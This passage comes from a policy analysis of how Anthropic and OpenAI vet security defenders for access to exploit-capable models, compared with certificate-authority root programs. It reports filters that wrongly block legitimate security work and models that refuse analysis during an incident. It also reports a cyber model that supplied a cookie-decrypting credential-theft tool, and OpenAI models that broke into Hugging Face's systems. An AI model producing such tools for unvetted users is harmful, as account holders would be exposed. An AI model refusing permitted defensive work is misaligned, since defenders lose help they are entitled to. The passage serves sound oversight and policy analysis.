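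The settlement also inconvenienced ordinary programmers. Anthropic brought Fable back with new classifiers that blocked more security tasks, and warned that they would also catch some routine coding and debugging for a while, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had relaxed safeguards on the company's less capable models. All members of the expanded program can use the Mythos models, but the filters block less in the higher tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

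| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming reported flaws | Attacking systems with the owner's permission, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Authorized attacks on power grids, flight systems or transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
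| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for the Defense tier shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. An organization must also attest that it protects its accounts, for example by replacing, at least every seven days, the keys its software uses to reach Claude.

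Anthropic asks for more evidence in the Red Team tier, and what it asks for depends on the applicant. A security firm can qualify with one recognized credential, such as a testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference with the confidential parts removed. A company's own testing team must show that someone with authority over each system approves the test in advance.

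Anthropic prefers evidence it can check itself, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot is usually not enough. It relies on the applicant's word for some other requirements. For example, organizations in the two higher tiers must attest that they do background checks, but the published rules do not require an outside auditor to confirm this. Software enforces some of the account rules by withholding the looser filters from a workspace until its settings comply.

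Independent researchers cannot join the Red Team tier, however good their records are. The restriction makes some sense, because an organization can supervise its staff and has more to lose from breaking the rules, but it excludes people who work alone and write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. The earlier version of the program was less strict about this kind of work. A single approval covered both basic penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) and red teaming, according to Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email that a company called Fintable has put online.

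Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government. A new applicant must show that it is authorized to test critical systems and explain what it cannot do in the Red Team tier. Glasswing's existing members move into the Specialized tier, according to Claims Journal, so many of the tier's first members are organizations that Anthropic chose before it published these rules. A foreign bank that wants Specialized access to test its own payment system needs a review that involves US officials.

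### Monitoring, customers and removal

Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic staff can review conversations that automatic checks flag. Some organizations are exempt and can use the models for internal work without Anthropic storing their data. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would help firms that work with their clients' unpatched vulnerabilities.

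By default, members may work only on their own systems or on independent research such as bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells. In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and send the customer finished work that they have reviewed, never the model's raw output. Anthropic is not yet accepting products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

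These services help defenders who would never pass the vetting or never apply. Anthropic's OSS Scanner also helps them by offering open-source projects free scans with its strongest models. The project receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but not a tool that could be used to attack others.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Serving customers without approval is also a ground for removal. In June, Anthropic had asked the government for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own rules are fairly clear about what evidence to bring, but they do not promise a refused applicant reasons and do not mention an appeal. The applicant can try again after seven days.

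### OpenAI's Daybreak

On April 16, OpenAI named the first organizations in its Trusted Access for Cyber program in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). In August it divided the program into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removes the filters around a general-purpose model. Blue does not change the model's training to refuse some requests. Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work.

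OpenAI compared Blue and Red access on requests for advanced techniques, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. One request was for a tool that gets around the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. A thief could use such a tool to take over someone's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber provided it, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue access. On this evidence, admitting the wrong person to Red is a far more serious mistake than admitting them to Blue.

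Individual applicants must be at least 18. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor leaves much to OpenAI's judgment, and an applicant cannot prove it with a certificate. Red requires separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

OpenAI monitors members, limits them to approved uses and makes them attest that their work is lawful. Since September it has required individual members to sign in with a hardware security key. Its contract also makes most customers pay for third-party claims if someone breaks the access terms, and the usual cap on their liability doesn't apply. A large company can insure against this more easily than a small one.

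OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists sixteen security and consulting firms as partners, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and KPMG. These firms can use the models in work for their customers, but the customers do not get access to the models. Axios called the two AI developers "kingmakers" because a security firm's competitiveness now depends partly on which models it can use. Both developers make money from the firms they admit, which gives them a reason to approve large customers.

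OpenAI has tried to reach defenders who have less money. In September 2026, it committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people protecting essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

The table sets the two programs side by side.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals for the lowest tier, organizations for all three | Individuals and organizations |
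| What the company checks | Identity, described work and, in higher tiers, specific credentials | Identity, risk, intended use and likely benefit to security |
| Monitoring | Stored data and human review of flagged use, with some exemptions | Monitoring of use, with logging and human oversight in some partners' work |
| Who decides | Anthropic, with the US government for the Specialized tier | OpenAI |
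| Are members named? | Some | Some, including its partner firms |
| Reasons for refusal | Not promised | Applicants report a general message |
| Keeping or losing access | Anthropic can withdraw it for policy violations | Individuals must meet account-security rules to keep it |
| Challenging a refusal | Reapply after seven days | Applicants say support could not change the result |

### Blocked and refused researchers

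Most complaints about Anthropic concern its filters. The company has acknowledged that many users find Fable's safeguards too broad. Dianne Penn, who manages products there, told Axios that Anthropic was being deliberately conservative at launch and might turn away some legitimate security work. According to Baran, more than 100 security researchers objected that the June order, which took both models offline, was hampering legitimate defensive research.

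van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes one such block. On September 26 Claude stopped partway through a programming session and handed the work to a weaker model. The filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can react to text the user has not noticed. Van de Meer applied to the verification program that day and got in. Passing the vetting does not end the problem, though. Anthropic warns members that the filters may still block work their tier allows, and says it is trying to reduce these errors.

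A block does the most harm during an attack, when a defender cannot wait for an application to be approved. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was in this position in 2026 after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the incident (Poireault, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Goller thought Daybreak Blue closed this gap, but it does so only for organizations that have already joined or that OpenAI can approve within hours.

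OpenAI's applicants have complained more about the vetting itself. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes an applicant who passed the identity check by Persona, an outside service, but was still refused. Anthropic had verified the same person instantly. OpenAI told the applicant that either it could not verify their identity or the account was ineligible, but not which. Support staff said they could neither find out what was wrong nor pass the case to anyone who could.

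Two other people on the forum had access and lost it or feared losing it. One had been in the program since April but could not use the required account security with a work email address. Support suggested opening a personal account, which OpenAI then refused, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. The other lost Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault that OpenAI confirmed. Support told this member to reapply, and the new application failed. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, the member reports that support called the result "definitive" and said it could not restore the earlier approval.

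A few forum posts cannot show how often OpenAI wrongly refuses people, and the posters may have left out facts that counted against them. OpenAI may also have a reason to keep refusals vague, since a precise explanation would help an impostor prepare a better application. That reason does not apply to the member who lost access through OpenAI's error. OpenAI had already approved this person and, by the member's account, knew it was at fault, but nobody the member could reach could correct the error.

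## What carries over to vetting defenders, and what does not

The closest published comparison is between access to hacking-capable AI and coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the software's maker time to fix it before they publish. Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at Comcast make this comparison in a paper for Aspen Digital. They argue that AI developers should not decide alone who gets early access, because no single company knows all the technology that critical industries run on, and because unexplained choices give some firms an advantage over their competitors.

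Garg and colleagues want a public framework that defines who is eligible, what members must do, who gets access first, who coordinates, and who sets the rules. Comcast runs a large communications network and would probably be eligible itself. Noopur Davis, one of the four co-authors, is also on the board of Entrust, which lost its place in the root stores in 2024. The paper does not discuss root programs, so the comparisons below are inferences from the certificate record. The cited sources support particular facts, not the comparisons themselves.

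### Published criteria

Anthropic already tells applicants what evidence to bring, in some respects more precisely than Mozilla does, but it says much less about what would make it refuse someone. It could publish a list like Mozilla's that classes forging a client's permission as unacceptable, hiding an owner as a serious concern, and slow answers as a warning sign. OpenAI has more to gain from such a list because its criteria are vaguer. A few worked examples of accepted and refused applications would also help.

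The criteria are easy to write, but criminals can read them too. Someone who knows that Anthropic expects a small firm to have been registered for a year can register a company and wait. A developer can limit this problem by publishing its standards but keeping secret how it detects fraud.

Criteria also apply to the organization, not to the individual employees who use the model. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, warns businesses that a vendor's approval does not make them ready to use these models safely. Someone who takes over an employee's account gets all the access the employer qualified for. Symantec had a similar problem when partners it had not properly supervised issued certificates under its name.

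### Public discussion of applicants

A Mozilla-style discussion would name each applicant and let former clients, rivals and researchers comment for several weeks. This would probably help reveal who is behind an applicant. Researchers used company records to link TrustCor to a maker of data-gathering software, and they could check a security firm the same way.

Public comment would be less useful for judging competence. Andrew Ayer found CommScope's errors by reading its test certificates, but a security firm's reports to its clients are confidential. Commenters would have to rely mostly on the firm's reputation, and some would be competitors with a reason to damage it.

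Publishing names also shows attackers whose accounts to steal. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026), Cory Ondrejka, chief technology officer of the military software company Onebrief, supports verified access while accepting that intruders would steal credentials to get it. He acknowledges that Onebrief has a commercial interest in the rules. For an individual researcher who exposes government spyware, being named could lead to worse harm than a stolen password.

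A narrower version seems workable. The developer could publish the names and owners of only those organizations that apply for the strongest tools, and take comments in private. Outsiders could then report a hidden owner, though they could not see how the applicant answered.

### Outside audits

An auditor could check whether the owner of each tested system had given permission, whether former employees still had access, and how the firm stored information about its clients' unfixed flaws. The auditor could also confirm the background checks that Anthropic now takes on trust.

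AI developers need audits less than root programs do in one respect, because they can usually read what their members ask the model, whereas a root program cannot watch a CA verify its customers. But a developer cannot tell from its records whether a bank really agreed to a test. Convincing permission letters are easy to forge, especially with a language model.

A developer could check for permission itself by picking some of a firm's jobs at random and contacting the owners of the systems, much as Mozilla's reviewers independently contact an applicant's auditor. Suppose 5% of a large firm's jobs lack permission. A check of ten jobs has a 40% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95^10), and raising that chance to 90% takes about 45 jobs. The developer has to choose the sample, because the firm could leave out its riskiest jobs, as Fina's internal checks left out test certificates.

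Yearly outside audits would be a much heavier burden on a company with five employees than on one with five thousand. The auditors would also depend on fees from the companies they examine, as CAs' auditors do.

### Partial admission

The access tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI already resemble the limits that browser makers put on some CAs. A closer equivalent of a name constraint would restrict a member to particular systems. For example, a bank could prove that it controls its domain by publishing a code there, as a CA's customers do, and the developer's software would then let the tester's model connect only to that bank.

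This would help with tests of live systems, but it would fail when the member analyzes software on its own computer, because a flaw in one bank's payment program exists at every other bank that uses the program. A browser can reject a certificate outside its permitted domain, but no similar check stops an exploit from working on the wrong machine.

Managed services are another form of partial admission, much like the arrangement Mozilla offered DigitalTrust. OpenAI lets approved partners use its cyber models in security products, managed services and work for individual clients. A hospital can benefit from the models without being vetted itself, but it has to buy from a firm that OpenAI chose.

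### Public records when the work is secret

Certificate Transparency can publish certificates because their contents are not secret, apart from some internal names. But a defender's questions to a model often describe flaws that nobody has fixed. BetaKit's *Why the threat of Anthropic's Mythos demonstrates the need for sovereign AI* quotes Mozilla's technology chief as counting 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found at Mozilla. A public log of that work would have given attackers a list of vulnerabilities to try.

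Delaying publication helps only if the record of a member's work stays secret until users have installed the repair, which could take years for hospital equipment. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an experiment with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

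A developer could instead publish a hash of each session in an append-only log. An investigator who later obtained the session could confirm that nobody had altered it. At 32 bytes per hash, a million sessions would need 32 megabytes. But a hospital could not learn from a hash that someone has been planning an attack on it, so possible victims would not get the warning that Certificate Transparency provides.

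The best substitute is probably an independent inspector who can read a random sample of sessions in confidence. Mozilla made a similar compromise when it decided to keep CAs' detailed control reports private. A few inspectors will notice less than thousands of outsiders would, and members would have to trust the inspectors with knowledge of their flaws.

Developers could still publish how many applicants they admitted and refused, how long decisions took, and how results differed by country and applicant size. Those figures would reveal no vulnerabilities and would show whether the complaints on OpenAI's forum were typical.

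### Removal with notice and reasons

Google gave Entrust's customers more than four months because websites needed time to replace their certificates. A security firm's clients usually need less time to adjust when the firm loses access, because the reports and repairs they have already received remain useful. However, a client in the middle of an attack could suffer badly.

Advance notice is also more dangerous here, because a member planning an attack could use the remaining time to prepare it. A developer should suspend access at once if it suspects an attack. For late paperwork or faulty account settings, it could move the member to a lower tier and set a deadline for fixing the problem, just as root programs give CAs time to correct their documents.

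Developers can usually give reasons for a refusal without revealing how they detect misuse. If a developer writes "Your registration document did not match the name on the account", an honest firm knows what to correct, though the message also helps a forger somewhat. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, had an "Appeals" section and said the company expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". Under the current rules, refused applicants can reapply.

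### Several independent gatekeepers

Having several independent gatekeepers has almost opposite effects in the two systems. A CA needs all the major browsers to accept it, so the strictest browser has the most influence over its conduct. Defenders and attackers each need only one good model, so the most lenient developer has the most influence over who gets access.

Suppose that three developers each wrongly admit 5% of impostors and refuse 5% of honest applicants, and that their errors are independent. An honest applicant who tries all three has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being refused by all of them (0.05^3), while an impostor who does the same has about a 14% chance of being admitted by at least one (1 − 0.95^3). In practice the errors would overlap, because developers ask for similar evidence.

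The harm also spreads differently. Unmitigated Risk's *Another Sleeping Giant* points out that Fina's false certificates endangered only people whose software relied on Microsoft's list. If one AI developer accepts a criminal as a defender, the criminal can attack anyone, including the customers of developers that refused the criminal access.

A shared list of rejected applicants would close this gap, but one mistaken entry could shut an honest firm out of every program. Developers could instead share evidence of proven fraud and still make their own decisions, as root programs do when they share applications through the CCADB. Grindal et al. (2024) argue that browser makers and CAs cooperate because they depend on each other. Rival AI developers depend on each other less. They would all suffer if a disaster led to harsh regulation, but each gains customers by making its program easier to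 join.

### A five-person firm applies

Ziwa Security, a hypothetical company in Nairobi, has been registered for three years and tests the systems of two banks and a hospital. Two of its five employees hold recognized certifications in attack techniques, but the firm has no accreditation and no public credit for finding a flaw. It wants to use a model that can write exploits to prove that a weakness in the hospital's records system is real.

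Under a Mozilla-style review, Ziwa would first publish the names of its owners and a statement of how it gets permission for tests, who can use the model and how it stores what it finds. It would then pay an auditor to confirm this, both at the start and every year afterward. A reviewer would contact the auditor and might ask Ziwa to complete a trial on a practice network, in place of the test websites that Mozilla requires from CAs.

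Six weeks of questions would follow. Someone might see on Ziwa's website that it recovers data from phones for the police, and ask whether that is surveillance. Ziwa could explain the service. But if a rival asked who Ziwa's clients were, Ziwa could not answer without telling criminals which hospital had weaknesses worth looking for.

The reviewer would then compare Ziwa's statement with the rules and publish the findings. The developer would decide after another seven days for objections. If it said no, Ziwa could appeal, and anyone could compare the decision with the evidence. Mozilla's process can take up to two years for new CAs.

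Anthropic's procedure asks for less and is much faster. According to the program's rules, which Anthropic has updated since October, Ziwa would go through these steps:

1. It opens an account of a type that can get the Red Team tier, and an administrator submits the firm's legal name, address and registration number.
2. It attests to six security measures, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections.
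3. It takes the route for smaller firms, sending its testers' certifications, public information about its services and a recent report with the client's details removed. A single recent public credit for finding a flaw, in the firm's name, could have replaced all of these.
4. It waits for a decision. Anthropic aims for two weeks but says high demand is making these reviews slower. If Ziwa qualifies for the Defense tier, it gets that in the meantime.
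5. It applies separately to use the model for clients, which should take about another week, and names a company officer who takes responsibility.

The fifth step matters more to Ziwa than to a bank with its own testing team, because Ziwa's business is testing other people's systems. If everything goes to plan, Ziwa can start work for the hospital after about three weeks.

Ziwa would be far better off with Anthropic's procedure if it succeeded. If it failed, it might not learn why, and could reapply a week later with the same mistake. The two certified testers required would also make up 40% of Ziwa's staff, compared with 2% at a firm of 100. R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that "the little guy tends to lose" whenever a company or a regulator rations access.

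Ziwa may still be the sort of defender a program should want. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) divides defenders into three groups: keystone defenders, critical organizations with weak security, and less critical "force multipliers". Ziwa's hospital probably belongs in the second group, and Ziwa, which protects several clients at once, in the third. A developer that looks only at an applicant's own size would miss this.

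### Twenty-three applicants or thousands

With three six-week discussions at a time, the CCADB can hold about 26 a year. At that rate, discussing the 23 requests Mozilla had in February 2024 would take 46 weeks.

AI developers have far more applicants to vet. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) notes that OpenAI described expanding its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. If that meant, for example, 3,000 individuals and 300 teams, a developer holding 26 discussions a year would need 127 years to discuss them all. To finish in one year, it would have to run about 380 discussions at once. If two volunteers reviewed each application, they would have to complete 6,600 reviews in total.

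The table shows the estimated number of staff needed, assuming that a thorough review takes 40 hours, a basic identity check takes half an hour, and a reviewer works 1,800 hours a year. The 40-hour figure is a guess, because Mozilla does not publish how long its reviews take.

| Workload | Calculation | Hours | Reviewers for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's queue | 23 × 40 | 920 | 0.5 |
| Thorough review of every defender | 3,300 × 40 | 132,000 | 73 |
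| Thorough review of teams, identity check for individuals | 300 × 40 + 3,000 × 0.5 | 13,500 | 7.5 |

A large AI developer could afford 73 reviewers, but it might struggle to find that many people who can judge a security firm, while seven or eight would be much easier to find. This supports what Anthropic and OpenAI already do, which is to check most people quickly and reserve close review for access to the strongest tools.

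Reviewing appeals would take too little time to justify the lack of an appeal process. If a developer wrongly refused 2% of the 3,300 applicants, it would turn away 66 honest people. Reviewing their cases at four hours each would take 264 hours, or about seven weeks of one person's time. Even if three times as many people appealed, the work would take less than half of one employee's year.

### Removal cannot take back what a member has learned

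When a browser maker stops trusting a CA, it can reject even the certificates that the CA has already issued. An AI developer can close a member's account but cannot take back what the member has learned about a flaw or delete a copied exploit, so a member who misuses access for one week may do most of the damage in that time.

Repairs offer a partial answer, because an exploit loses much of its value once people have fixed the flaw it uses, somewhat as a stolen key loses its value when the certificate expires. The safety of the vetting program therefore depends partly on how quickly people fix flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that restricting access gives defenders a head start, which they will waste unless somebody sorts the findings and gets the repairs to those who need them.

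Developers can also limit how much a new member can do at first. A firm might start with access to one client's systems and a small monthly allowance, then get more after it completes several jobs and the systems' owners confirm that they gave permission. This would slow down honest newcomers, but it would give the developer some evidence of how the firm behaves. Root programs get such evidence by requiring a CA to follow the rules before they admit it.

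A defender's power can also grow after admission. A new CA can vouch for any website from its first day and gains no further technical power. Anthropic's program covers its current models and, as Anthropic wrote in October, "new models moving forward", so a firm that proved itself trustworthy with one model may receive a much more dangerous one without a new review.

Safer models could make up for some of this. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, announced on November 5, to be more cautious about users' intent. But unless the developer checks who owns a system, the model has only the user's account. It would be sensible to review members of the highest tiers again after each large jump in model ability, and feasible with a few hundred members.

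### The company that vets also sells

Mozilla charges CAs nothing for inclusion, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models to the people they vet, so they can lose a customer whenever they refuse someone. OpenAI also subsidizes defenders through Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, and a water company that depends on that subsidy has a good reason not to criticize OpenAI's vetting in public.

Root programs have conflicts of interest too, since Google and Microsoft judge CAs that compete with their own. An AI developer also has a strong reason to keep criminals out, because one attack by a vetted customer could cost it more than that customer would ever pay. It has less reason to avoid wrongly refusing a small firm such as Ziwa, since nobody is likely to notice the mistake.

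A developer could keep its reviewers separate from its sales staff and publish approval rates for large and small customers. A more thorough remedy would move some decisions outside the company. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call the companies' programs important but limited in scope and propose a federal one. A federal program would reduce the commercial conflict, but an American agency would have little reason to give a hospital in Nairobi priority.

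### A refused defender can use another model

A CA outside the root stores can hardly sell website certificates, but a defender who is refused access to a commercial model can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it without anyone's permission. Hugging Face did this in July 2026, after commercial models refused to analyze an attack on its servers. Ondrejka recounts that the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

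Epoch AI has the latest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. On October 16, 2026, it found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

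The two estimates do not show that the gap widened between July and October, because Epoch and AISI used different tests and different models. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released in most of 2025. It also cautioned that its result could not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

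A lag of about half a year before open-weight models catch up weakens the case for slow vetting. If Ziwa waited two years for a decision, open-weight models would probably have overtaken the model it first asked for long before the answer came. Even Mozilla's best case of four to six months would use up most of the advantage of early access. A root program can vet slowly because a CA's certificates are no less useful to the CA two years later.

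The lag also limits what a refusal achieves against criminals. If the strongest closed models stay half a year ahead, defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws first, which is why AISI calls the gap a preparation time. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) would then go too far in arguing that governments can no longer confine these abilities to people with good intentions. A developer that keeps honest defenders out during those months wastes part of the advantage that vetting is meant to create.

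Open-weight models are also a poor substitute for many small organizations. The Cisco researcher David Bianco points out that hosting such models is Hugging Face's business, while most organizations lack the expertise to switch to one in the middle of an attack. In *The safety penalty* (2026), he advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to have a fallback ready. Price is less of an obstacle. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

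### Governments have given direct orders

Kazakhstan and the European Union both tried to override the browser makers, with limited success. The US government moved faster with AI. If Ziwa had been using Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the order against foreign nationals would have cut off its access regardless of its record, and the partial return of access two weeks later would not have helped it.

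OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that officials were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Security experts had already asked the government for an "open, scientific and transparent process" (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*).

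Root programs are not fully independent of governments. Mozilla refuses CAs that cannot contract with a US-based company, whatever their conduct. It publishes this rule, so a CA in a sanctioned country can tell whether it is eligible before it pays for audits. AI developers could similarly tell members when a loss of access results from a government order, unless the law forbids it, and keep such cases separate from refusals under their own criteria.

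Separating the reasons for government involvement would also help. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments assessing a model, outside evaluators testing its safety, and defenders using it. A government can have good reason to inspect a model before release without also choosing which hospitals and security firms may use it. Anthropic's top tier still combines the two roles, since the US government takes part in reviewing each applicant.
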